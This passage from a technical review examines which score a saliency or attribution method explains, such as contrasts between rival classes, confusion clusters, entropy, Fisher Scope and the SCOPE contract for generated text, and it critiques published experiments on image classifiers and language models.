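The mean contrast works badly when there are many classes. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the maps for the 199 other species largely cancelled each other out, leaving a map almost the same as an ordinary Grad-CAM map. The max contrast has a different fault. Its maps for the first-ranked and second-ranked classes differ only in sign, and the third-ranked class has no influence on either. In one of Wang and Wang's photographs, the weighted contrast revealed that the bird's head supported the top-ranked species but supported the third-ranked species more, which the max contrast did not show.

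For gradient methods, the weighted contrast has the same pattern as an attribution for the softmax probability, so software can compute it in one backward pass from the probability. Computing it from the logits avoids saturation, so the weighted contrast is still about (0, 10, −5) when the toy input is multiplied by ten.

Wang and Wang tested the maps on five datasets of similar-looking birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. They used only images on which the second-ranked class had a probability above 0.1, and blurred everything except the regions with positive credit for one of the top two classes. They then measured that class's share of the two classes' combined probability, which should rise if the map is good. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the bird experiment with their own code. The table gives the Grad-CAM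 results from both papers.

| Study | Class explained | Share before blurring | After, using the logit map | After, using the weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | First-ranked | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 |
| Wang and Wang | Second-ranked | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Eriksson and colleagues | First-ranked | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Second-ranked | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

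The benefit of the weighted contrast is clearest for the second-ranked class. Regions with positive credit in that class's logit map often supported the first-ranked class too, so with those regions kept, the second-ranked class still scored below the first on average. With the regions from the weighted contrast kept instead, it scored well above the first.

Eriksson and colleagues also confirmed a second experiment, which changed each pixel slightly in the direction given by the sign of its attribution. Changes based on the max or weighted contrast raised the class's probability and the model's accuracy, while changes based on the ordinary or mean version mainly raised the logit. To reproduce this, Eriksson and colleagues had to correct an equation and contact Wang and Wang, who had used a perturbation limit of 0.003 instead of the published 0.001. They could not reproduce the appearance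 of the heat maps. Their maps had much larger negative areas, and the original paper does not describe how Wang and Wang drew theirs.

Their more serious objection is that every result uses probability to measure success. A method that explains the probability should beat one that explains the logit on such a test. The agreement between the two studies shows that the numbers are sound, but not that the weighted contrast answers every user's question better.

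The advantage also depends on the model being unsure. When Eriksson and colleagues used only images on which the second-ranked class had a probability below 0.1, the positive regions worked about equally well with either map. After blurring, the average share of the first-ranked class was 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted contrast. On such images the second-ranked class often has a probability below 0.001, close to that of the third, and the maps of the many unlikely classes tend to cancel out. Eriksson and colleagues point out that a contrast can still be useful if the confident prediction is wrong, because a developer can compare the predicted class directly with the correct one.

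### Separate maps or contrasted maps

When an image contains several objects, weighting rival classes by probability can give the most weight to a class that describes a different object. In one photograph used by Xie and colleagues, the classifier ResNet50 gave "cello" a probability of 0.839, "acoustic guitar" 0.081, "banjo" 0.036, "violin" 0.021 and "electric guitar" 0.008. The photograph shows two instruments, and of the other four classes, only "violin" is an alternative label for the instrument classified as "cello". A contrast for "cello" weighted by these probabilities would give "acoustic guitar" about half the total weight and "violin" only 13%.

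Xie and colleagues group the top classes into confusion clusters before contrasting them. They run the classifier on its training images, record the top labels for each image and group labels that often appear together. Most clusters contain lookalikes, such as hare and wood rabbit, but some contain objects that are often photographed together, such as a computer mouse and a keyboard.

The explanation then has two stages. The first contrasts each cluster with the other clusters, which locates the object. The logit of a cluster is

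$$z_C = \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{S_c}$$

so the cluster behaves like a single class whose probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. The second stage contrasts each class with the others in its cluster and shows only evidence inside the region found in the first stage. For the two instruments, the first stage separated the cello and violin cluster from the guitars and banjo. The second showed that the bottom of the instrument's body favoured "cello" over "violin", while the middle of the strings favoured "violin".

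Xie and colleagues ran the comparison with separate maps on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and explained up to five top classes for each image. Two baselines contrasted each class with all the other top classes at once. One subtracted the other classes' map from the class's map, and the other multiplied the class's map by the inverse of the other classes' map. Xie and colleagues scored each map by deleting its brightest pixels and tracking the probability of the class multiplied by one minus the probability of the other classes in the cluster. One measure is the area under the resulting curve, and the other is the total drop, with a penalty for maps that highlight many pixels.

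They also ran a user study with 60 postgraduates who had trained image models and 60 first-year undergraduates who had not. Each participant saw maps from only one method and had to match two maps to two easily confused labels. The table shows the results for ResNet50 with RISE, a method that finds important regions by randomly masking the image.

| Maps | Area, in thousandths (lower is better) | Drop, in hundredths (higher is better) | Experts' accuracy | Non-experts' accuracy |
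|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate map for each class | 5.18 | 8.19 | 45% | 40% |
| One stage, subtraction | 4.65 | 8.35 | Not tested | Not tested |
| One stage, multiplication | 4.96 | 7.01 | 57% | 51% |
| Two stages | 4.08 | 8.97 | 83% | 75% |

With separate maps, participants did no better than chance (50%). This is strong evidence that separate maps do not explain a choice between two similar classes. In one example, GoogleNet gave "screwdriver" 0.49 and "syringe" 0.38, and their Grad-CAM maps were almost identical. Contrasting the two highlighted the handle for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe".

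In the deletion test, contrast alone did not always improve the map. One-stage multiplication produced a smaller drop than separate maps did. One-stage subtraction achieved about half of the two-stage method's improvement in area but only a fifth of its improvement in the drop, so the rest came from the clusters. However, the test compares each class with its rivals in the same cluster, as the second stage does. This puts the one-stage maps at a disadvantage because they make a broader comparison.

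Another limitation of the matching task is that participants can answer from their own knowledge. A participant who sees a red cross highlighted will match the map to "ambulance" because they know what ambulances look like. The task tests whether the maps differ in ways people recognise, so the deletion tests are still needed to check that the highlighted pixels matter to the model.

### Classes and groups of classes

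The two stages in Xie and colleagues' method differ both in their foils and in how broad a category they explain. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) treats these as two separate choices. One is whether to ask a pointwise question, which has no foil, or a contrastive one. The other is whether to explain a single class or a group.

| | Single class | Group of classes |
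|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Why husky? | Why dog? |
| Contrastive | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why car and not truck? |

A question can also combine the levels, as in "why sports car and not other cars?". The taxonomy is useful because readers can't tell from a heat map which question it answers. Fur texture may explain why a photograph shows a husky and not a shih-tzu, but it does little to explain why the photograph shows a dog and not a cat.

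To produce maps for the new questions, Elisha and colleagues change only the score in each method. A group's score is the sum of its classes' scores, and the score for contrasting class $A$ with group $G$ is $f_A - \sum_{c \in G} f_c$. Their car group has ten classes, so "sports car" is contrasted with the other nine. If the scores are logits, as in their Grad-CAM example, a feature that raises all ten by 1 changes the contrast score by $1 - 9 = -8$, so it counts strongly against "sports car" even though it favours no car over another. Averaging the nine logits instead of summing them would remove this effect, as would using the cluster logit of Xie and colleagues.

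Elisha and colleagues also propose one measure for each of four questions. Each measure is computed by masking the highlighted pixels in steps of 10% and tracking how the relevant probabilities change. Their evaluation covered four networks and three datasets, with groups of at least five classes drawn from the WordNet dictionary. These are the scores for ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC images, where higher is better.

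| Method | Class against class | Class against its group | Group alone | Group against group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 25.5 | 5.2 | 46.5 | 36.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.8 | 4.7 | 42.1 | 33.0 |
| Score-CAM | 22.2 | 4.4 | 40.1 | 32.0 |
| SHAP | 16.4 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 27.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.8 | 2.8 | 27.6 | 23.2 |

Elisha and colleagues use a different formula for each column of scores, so the columns do not support their conclusion that groups are easier to explain than fine distinctions between classes. The "group alone" measure averages the fall in probability over all the classes in the group. Probabilities sum to one, so this average cannot exceed 0.2 for five or more classes. Scores above 40 therefore cannot be percentages, which makes comparisons between columns unsafe.

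Comparisons within a column are safer, and they rank the methods in the same order for all four questions. But the evaluation gave every method the score that matched the question. It never applied an ordinary map for "sports car" to the class-against-class test, so it can't show how much is lost by answering the wrong question. The paper emphasizes users but includes no user study.

Several of the same researchers developed the leading method, which ranked only third among the methods for convolutional networks on the drop measure of Xie and colleagues. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that the older measure is flawed. The low rank is not itself evidence of a flaw, although the measure does depend on an arbitrary brightness threshold.

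### Why this word and not that one

A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so the foil makes an even greater difference. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input gives the most credit to "from", the last word of the prompt. That word explains why the next one ends in "-ing", but many other verbs would fit. The word with the most credit becomes "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

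Yin and Neubig adapted three methods to explain the difference between the scores of the predicted token and an alternative, called the foil, instead of the score of one token. In the erasure version, for example, they removed an input token and measured how much this difference changed. They tested the methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". A grammatical rule identifies the word that should determine the correct form, in this case "teenagers". Across 12 such patterns, the contrastive versions generally ranked this word higher than the ordinary versions did, for both GPT-2 and the similar model GPT-Neo. Ordinary explanations sometimes did worse than random scores. The contrastive versions' advantage usually grew with the distance between the determining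 word and the prediction.

In a user study, ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two candidate words, and had to choose the one to which GPT-2 gave the higher probability. They gave 4,000 answers, 800 for each type of explanation. The sentences were balanced so that GPT-2 was right half the time.

| Explanation shown | Students' accuracy | Accuracy when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
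|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | Not applicable |
| Gradient times input, ordinary | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that the improvements in accuracy are statistically significant after accounting for differences between students and word pairs. The improvements are small, about 1.5 percentage points. With 800 answers, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a simple comparison would not distinguish the improvements from chance. Usefulness ratings for erasure rose far more than accuracy did, which suggests that people can find an explanation much more helpful without predicting the model's output much better.

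Yin and Neubig also looked for foils that lead to similar explanations. They computed contrasts between common words and 10,000 possible foils, then grouped the foils by which input words received credit. When the predicted word was "he", for instance, female pronouns formed a group. The groups could help with choosing a foil, since two foils from the same group give nearly the same explanation.

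### What a contrast leaves out

The attribution for A minus B gives $x_1$ no credit, even though $x_1$ strongly affects the prediction. Setting it to zero raises the probability of C from 0.030 to 0.186 and makes A and B less likely without changing the ratio between them. The feature makes C less likely, but the contrast between A and B doesn't show this because it doesn't include C. The word "from" plays the same role in the prompt about the dog. A reader who sees only the explanation for "barking rather than crying" would not learn why the model expected a verb ending in "-ing". A pointwise explanation alongside the contrast would show what supports both candidates.

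A contrast also doesn't identify which change to the input would alter the prediction. Yin and Neubig distinguish contrastive explanations, which explain why the model chose one output over another, from counterfactual explanations, which explain how to change the input so that the model prefers the other output. In the toy model, lowering $x_1$ from 1 to −1 changes the logits to −1, −1.5 and 0, so C becomes the prediction. A minus B would suggest that changing $x_1$ is pointless, because A leads B by 0.5 both before and after the change.

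Even for the chosen pair, the attribution (0, 1, −0.5) does not show how far a feature has to move before B overtakes A. This happens when $x_2$ falls below 0.5 or when $x_3$ rises above 2. A reader can calculate these thresholds from the formula because the toy model is linear. A deep network's gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the current input, and changing the input in the gradient's direction may produce an image unlike anything in the training data.

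Finding a real counterfactual requires a search over inputs. Wang et al. (2023), in *Counterfactual-Based Saliency mAP*, base their contrastive maps on a search for a valid perturbation that changes little of the image and stays close to the data distribution. Wang and Wang's blurring experiments also change the input, and on average this moves the second-ranked class ahead of the top class. But the experiments blur everything without positive credit, on images where the two classes were already fairly close, so they do not show the smallest sufficient change.

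## Can the whole prediction, or its confidence, be the target?

Someone may want to know why a model is unsure, or what shaped its prediction as a whole. Neither question is about a single class, so the score being explained has to be computed from all the probabilities together.

### Entropy in the toy model

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k P_k \log P_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two coins in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693, and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.06. The toy model's entropy is 0.778, and the maximum for three classes is 1.099.

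The derivative of entropy with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $-P_k(\log P_k + H)$, which is −0.165 for A, 0.083 for B and 0.082 for C. Raising the logit of A therefore lowers the entropy, while raising either of the others increases it. Since $x_1$ raises the logits of A and B by 2 each, its attribution is 2 × (−0.165 + 0.083) = −0.164. Gradient times input for all three features is (−0.164, −0.165, 0.042), where negative numbers mean less uncertainty. Although $x_1$ had zero attribution in the contrast between A and B, it raises the model's confidence by making C less likely.

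Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same function to every logit does not affect its attribution. The attribution also changes little at near-ties. When $x_2$ falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and the top class switches from A to B, the entropy attribution moves from (−0.189, −0.025, −0.022) to (−0.190, −0.022, −0.025).

However, entropy does not show which class the model is confident in. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes the prediction to B, with a probability of 0.592, but raises entropy only from 0.778 to 0.825. Setting $x_1$ to zero leaves A as the prediction and raises entropy to 1.020. The gradient gave the two features almost equal credit because it describes only small changes. As $x_2$ falls, entropy rises while the probabilities of A and B converge, then drops as B becomes increasingly more likely than A.

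### Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, apply the same idea to language models. Such a model turns its input tokens into a final hidden state $y$, a list of numbers, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ with one row per vocabulary token to get the logits. For input token $t$, the Jacobian $J_t$ records how every number in $y$ changes with every number in the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. To avoid computing all of $J_t$ row by row, Liu and colleagues pick a direction $v$ in the space of hidden states and differentiate the single number $v^\top y$, which takes one backward pass for all the tokens:

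$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2$$

This vector-Jacobian product measures how far a tiny change to the token's embedding can move $y$ along $v$. The score is a length, so it is never negative and cannot show whether a token supported or opposed a prediction. The three variants differ only in $v$.

| Variant | Direction $v$ | Quantity explained |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The row of $W$ for a chosen token | That token's logit |
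| Fisher Scope | The direction that changes the probabilities most | The whole distribution |
| Temperature Scope | The direction of $y$ itself | The length of $y$, as a measure of confidence |

Semantic Scope is an ordinary logit gradient. In one example, it traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South".

Fisher Scope needs a less direct derivation because a gradient map of the KL divergence, an obvious score for the whole distribution, would be blank for every token. The divergence is measured between the original probabilities and those after a small change to a token. It is zero at the original input and can never be negative, so the original input is a minimum, where the slope is zero in every direction.

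The divergence does curve upwards, though, and tokens differ in how steeply. For a small change $\delta$ to a token's embedding,

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top J_t^\top F J_t\,\delta, \qquad F = W^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W$$

where $p$ is the list of probabilities. The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information matrix, comes directly from the logits, so no further passes through the network are necessary. In the toy model, a feature's curvature is the variance of its weights across the classes, with each class counted in proportion to its probability. The values are 0.117 for $x_1$, 0.239 for $x_2$ and 0.058 for $x_3$. The weights of $x_1$ are 2, 2 and 0, which differ only for the improbable class C, so $x_2$ comes first. SHAP-KL ranked $x_1$ first because it removes features completely instead of nudging them.

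Fisher Scope then keeps only the most sensitive direction of $F$. On LLaMA-3.2 1B, this direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, so it doesn't fully represent the whole distribution. Liu and colleagues found that using up to 256 directions improved their test results only slightly and took much more computation.

Temperature Scope relies on the fact that lengthening $y$ without changing its direction multiplies every logit by the same factor, which sharpens the probabilities. Liu and colleagues prove that, while the direction of $y$ stays fixed, ranking tokens by their effect on its length is the same as ranking them by their effect on entropy. Real tokens also change the direction of $y$. If the toy model's three features were the hidden state, Temperature Scope would give each the same score, 0.577, although $x_3$ has only a quarter of the effect of $x_1$ on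 entropy, with the opposite sign. The models in the paper also normalise the hidden state just before this step, which leaves each direction with essentially one possible length. These networks can therefore hardly change the length of $y$ alone, as the proof requires, and the link to entropy is at best approximate.

Temperature Scope is most useful when the model continues a series of numbers. In one case, the model predicted a bell-shaped distribution over about 20 numbers for the next value. Semantic Scope could explain only one of those numbers, such as "84", and not the width of the bell, which depends on all 20.

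### How well do target-blind scores work?

Liu and colleagues tested the variants on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using two datasets. The task in LAMBADA is to predict the last word of a story passage, and the task in the other is to predict the last word of an English translation from German. For 1,000 passages from each dataset, they replaced the embeddings of the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the fall in the correct token's log-probability. The baselines were gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, both applied to the correct token's logit.

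The best variant significantly beat the best baseline in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Of the other two, one was inconclusive and Integrated Gradients did better in the other. The table also compares Fisher Scope with Semantic Scope. These differ only in their target, so the comparison isolates the target's effect.

| Model | Best variant's lead over best baseline: LAMBADA | Translation | Fisher's lead over Semantic: LAMBADA | Translation |
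|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.055 | 0.029 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.141 | 0.025 (inconclusive) | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.162 | 0.081 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.110 | −0.145 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Many of these gaps are small. A lead of 0.029 means that removing the chosen tokens left the correct token about 3% less probable than removing the baseline's choice did. Even the largest lead, 0.162, corresponds to about 15%. Liu and colleagues also picked the best of three variants and the best of two baselines on the same passages they used to compare them, which slightly favours the variants. But Fisher Scope beat Semantic Scope in all 12 combinations.

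The results also depend on how tokens are removed. When Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with a padding token instead of zeros, a variant had the best or joint-best score in all 12 combinations, including the one where Integrated Gradients had scored best. But on Gemma-3 1B, all five methods scored 0.80 or 0.81 on LAMBADA, so the test no longer distinguished them.

Fisher and Temperature Scopes did surprisingly well, given that the test tracks one token and neither variant is given that token as its target. Liu and colleagues suggest that the input tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. A simpler explanation is that the test measures a log-probability, whereas every target-specific method in it explained a raw logit, which includes whatever raises all the logits together. Fisher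 and Temperature Scopes are unaffected by any such shared change. In the toy model, Fisher curvature and feature removal both rank $x_2$ above $x_1$, while the logit of A gives the opposite order.

The target-specific methods also lost part of their advantage because each reduced a token's attribution to a length, so tokens that opposed the correct answer counted the same as tokens that supported it. A fairer comparison would include the signed attribution for the correct token's log-probability. Until someone runs that comparison, the experiment is stronger evidence against using raw logits as the target than against targeting a specific token.

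Liu and colleagues believe they are the first to use gradients to explain a language model's full distribution. The claim is reasonable for Fisher Scope but too broad if it also covers explaining the model's confidence. Inseq's *Step Functions* describes a function for the entropy of the output distribution, included in Inseq, an explanation library for text models. The library's tutorial *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* explains that such functions can also serve as attribution targets.

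### Shapley values for uncertainty

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) begins with an example in which an outcome is normally distributed with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. The best prediction is $X$, so an ordinary SHAP explanation gives $X$ all the credit and $Z$ none, even though $Z$ determines how far to trust the prediction.

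Their solution is to calculate Shapley values for entropy. In the toy model, with missing features set to zero, these are −0.236 for $x_1$, −0.093 for $x_2$ and 0.009 for $x_3$. The values add up to the fall in entropy from 1.099 with no features to 0.778 with all three. Calculating Shapley values involves removing whole features, so $x_1$ gets much more credit than it did from the gradient.

Watson and colleagues describe two ways to define a model's uncertainty on real data when a feature is missing. The first averages the predictions over the feature's possible values and takes the entropy of the result. The second takes the entropy of each prediction and averages the entropies. If a model is certain of "yes" for one value of a feature and "no" for the other, and both values are equally common, the average prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.693. Under the first definition, the feature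 removes all of that uncertainty. Under the second, entropy is zero with or without the feature, so the feature's attribution is zero. The paper's experiments all use the second definition, which is easier to compute. The resulting attributions show why the model is more or less certain about this input than it is on average.

The most convincing experiment used simulated data in which features 1 to 5 controlled only the spread of the outcome and features 6 to 10 controlled only its mean. Shapley values for the predicted mean clustered around zero for the first group, and Shapley values for the predicted spread clustered around zero for the second. In a test on four small datasets, Watson and colleagues added noise to one randomly chosen feature, and the method gave that feature large positive or negative credit. The evidence from images and text is weaker because it consists of examples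 that look sensible, such as a film review in which the words "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained" raised the uncertainty.

Later work has extended the approach to other kinds of input and output. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) divides credit among the ambiguous phrases in a prompt. One language model finds the phrases, a second proposes clarifications, a third answers each clarified version and a fourth groups answers with the same meaning. A phrase receives credit when clarifying it reduces the entropy of the answers, which shows the user what to rephrase. Koenen and colleagues consider outputs with several parts, such as a temperature forecast for noon and 1 p.m. A feature may affect only how closely the two temperatures move together. Explaining their joint entropy would give that feature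 credit, whereas explaining the entropy of each hour separately would not.

### Disagreement between models

Uncertainty can also mean disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) use the variance of the models' predictions as the score. They compute an ordinary attribution for each model and then the covariance of these attributions across the ensemble. This gives a table with one entry for each pair of features. The entries add up to the variance if each model's attribution adds up to its prediction.

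The entries for pairs of features can cancel the features' own entries. Suppose one model gives two features credits of 1 and −1, and another gives them −1 and 1. Both models predict zero, so their predictions agree. Each feature's own entry in the table is 1, and the two entries for the pair are −1 each, which brings the total to zero. A heat map of only the features' own entries would show two sources of uncertainty where there is none. Bley and colleagues offer this simplified map as one option, along with another that shares the pair entries between the features. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which proposes a framework for evaluating uncertainty attributions, defines those attributions by the features' own entries alone.

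### Maps with no target

Some popular methods produce a map without any score to explain. Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, uses only a transformer's attention weights and works as follows:

1. Average the attention weights over all the heads in a layer.
2. Mix the result equally with an identity matrix, to represent the information that each position carries forward unchanged.
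3. Multiply the matrices of successive layers.

If the final position takes 30% of its information from a middle position, which took 50% of its own from the first word, that path contributes 15% to the first word's score.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In one sentence that it classified correctly, rollout gave high weight to both the subject, "article", and a misleading plural noun, "systems". These words point to opposite answers, but rollout cannot show this because its scores are never negative. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between a word's score and the effect of removing the word was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. On a different model, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, rollout's correlation with input gradients was only 0.13.

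Rollout never uses the final layer that turns the hidden state into class scores. Swapping the weights for "singular" and "plural" in that layer would reverse every prediction but leave the map unchanged. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) appropriately describes rollout as an account of how attention passes information, not of how the hidden states change.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020) do something similar for convolutional networks in *Eigen-CAM*. Their method finds the combination of channels that accounts for the most activation in the last convolutional layer and shows where in the image that combination is strongest. When they altered photographs imperceptibly so that the classifier VGG-16 changed its prediction, the Grad-CAM maps changed too, but the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical and still covered the object.

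Bany Muhammad and Yeasin present this as robustness, which is right for locating objects. But the map fails as an explanation of the decision, because it doesn't show why the prediction changed. Their inference that the alteration mainly affected the classification layers also doesn't follow, because a small but decisive change in the convolutional layers could lie outside the one combination that Eigen-CAM displays.

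The strongest pattern may not belong to the class of interest. *CAManim* (2023) includes a photograph of a cat and a dog in which Eigen-CAM highlighted the dog, although the class of interest was the cat. A user can ask for the second-strongest pattern instead, but has to know in advance which pattern belongs to which animal.

An Eigen-CAM map can support the claim that a region strongly activates the network, and a rollout map can support the claim that attention connects a word to the output. Neither can show whether the region or word counted for or against the predicted class. To find out, a user would have to mask the region or word and measure the effect on some output, which requires choosing a target.

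## What is the target when the output is text, a box or a mask?

A classifier makes one prediction per input, but a language model makes one for every token it writes. At each step the model ranks its whole vocabulary, then the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 200-token answer therefore involves 200 rankings, and a user could explain any of them.

The token that appears in the text is not always the top-ranked one, because many systems sample, drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities. If the toy model's three classes were tokens, sampling would produce B about 37% of the time. In those cases, an explanation of the top-ranked A would be about a token that isn't in the text. Explaining B is better, but the attribution can only show why B had a probability of 0.366, because the draw itself was random. Greedy decoding avoids the problem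 by always taking the top-ranked token.

Another option is to explain many candidates. SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation* treats GPT-2's 100 likeliest next words as 100 classes. For a prompt about scientists who discover unicorns "living in a", the list starts with "cave", "forest" and "small". The score for each word is its log odds:

$$\log \frac{P_c}{1-P_c} = S_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} e^{S_k}$$

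Substituting the softmax formula gives the right-hand side. The gradient of the log odds is the weighted contrast of Wang and Wang, so this score compares each word with its likely alternatives and does not saturate. For "cave", the log odds rise from −12.57 with the prompt masked to −2.91 with the full prompt. Half of that rise is attributed to the final "a", which would fit many other nouns equally well.

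### Several candidate tokens in one graph

Attribution graphs also cover several candidate next tokens. A graph traces paths from the input tokens, through features inside the model, to the logits of those candidates. The features come from transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate parts of the model using more interpretable units. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the public release of *circuit-tracer*, a library for making these graphs by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025).

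By default, the library starts with the most likely token and adds more until their probabilities total at least 0.95 or it has ten tokens. If the five most likely tokens had probabilities of 0.65, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03, it would keep all five, because the first four total only 0.93. The library then prunes the graph, keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the chosen logits.

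Including several candidate outputs in the graph can show whether a feature favors one over the others. One model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. Features for sport in general support "basketball", "football" and other sports. Basketball-related features, which the name helps to activate, support "basketball" and count against "football". If "basketball" were the only candidate, both groups would appear only as support for it.

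The rule works less well when no word is clearly the most likely. In the unicorn example, log odds of −2.91 give "cave" a probability of about 5%. If "cave" is the most likely word, as its place at the top of the list suggests, ten words can cover at most about half of the distribution, so a sampled word would have no node in the graph about half the time or more. Pruning can also remove a feature that matters only to one unlikely candidate, because the feature may account for too little of the total influence.

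Early versions of *circuit-tracer* could only explain top-ranked tokens. Since version 0.4.0, users can also choose any token, or any direction in the model's final hidden state space. They can therefore explain a sampled token that the default rule would not select, or the difference between the logits of "basketball" and "football".

### Three targets in one translation

After choosing which of a language model's output tokens to explain, one must also decide how to treat the tokens the model wrote before it, because they are part of the input for that token. This problem does not arise with an image classifier. Nguyen illustrates it with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and describes three ways to explain the result.

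A next-token explanation of "noir" divides credit between the prompt and the words already generated, "Le chien est". In the illustration, most of the credit goes to the generated words, which establish that a French adjective should follow.

An explanation can also target "noir" with "Le chien est" held fixed. The generated words stay in the input, but only the prompt can receive credit. The word with the most credit is now "black".

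The third target is the whole translation. The probability of a span is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the output token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the output before it. Only the prompt can receive credit.

The table uses invented probabilities to show how the last two targets differ. It gives each French word's probability when the model receives the whole prompt and when one English word is hidden. The preceding French words are the same in every column.

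| Output | Full prompt | "dog" hidden | "black" hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| chien | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| est | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| noir | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Summed log-probability | −0.49 | −3.78 | −3.48 |

When the target is the whole span, hiding "dog" lowers the score by 3.30 and hiding "black" lowers it by 3.00. When the target is "noir" alone, hiding "black" still lowers the score by 3.00, but hiding "dog" has no effect.

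That zero is correct for the question asked, but it leaves out an indirect effect. "Noir" is masculine because "chien" is. If the prompt had been about a cow, the translation would have been "La vache est noire". The English word "dog" therefore affected the form of the adjective through "Le chien", and keeping those words fixed excludes this effect. Seeing it would require changing the prompt and letting the model write a new translation.

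### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen proposes that every attribution for generated text should come with an Attribution Contract, a statement of five choices whose initials spell SCOPE.

| Element | What it specifies | Example: explaining "noir" from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number that the method divides | The log-probability of "noir" |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed | "Le chien est" |
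| Output | What the explanation is about | The token "noir" |
| Process | How the model generates its output | One token at a time, left to right |
| Eligible features | What can receive credit | The words of the prompt |

The contract partly overlaps with the definition by Leino and colleagues, in which the quantity of interest covers the score and output. Conditioning falls partly under their distribution of interest. Integrated Gradients normally fades in the whole text from a blank baseline, but if the generated words are held fixed, they are at full strength from the start and only the prompt fades in. The contract's advantage is that it requires the user to state whether the generated words are fixed.

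Nguyen most wants to prevent the self-attribution fallacy, which is treating the credit given to the model's own words as evidence about the prompt. Suppose a model includes a false claim in its summary of a document, and a developer who explains the false word finds that most of the credit goes to the words just before it in the summary. This only shows which words helped to predict the next one, so the developer would be wrong to conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error and start adjusting how the model generates text. A passage in the document could still have caused the error, and finding it requires an explanation that keeps the summary fixed and gives credit only to the document.

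Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to measure how much credit a model's own words receive. OLMoE-1B-7B, a public language model, answered 120 questions greedily in up to 16 tokens each, and the score was the logit of each token it produced. On average, ignoring signs, earlier generated tokens received 29% of the credit, the question 25%, and the system prompt (a set of standing instructions) 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, largely to the marker that opens the text, which tends to attract attention although it carries no content.

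The 29% would probably change with the length of the answer. The first token has no generated tokens before it, so their share starts at zero, and a long report would contain far more than 16 of them.

Hiding the generated words on a finished map doesn't fix the problem, because the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed when Nguyen repeated the calculation with those words fixed. Changing only the score had effects of a similar size.

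| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens eligible or fixed | 0.63 | 56% |
| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 43% |

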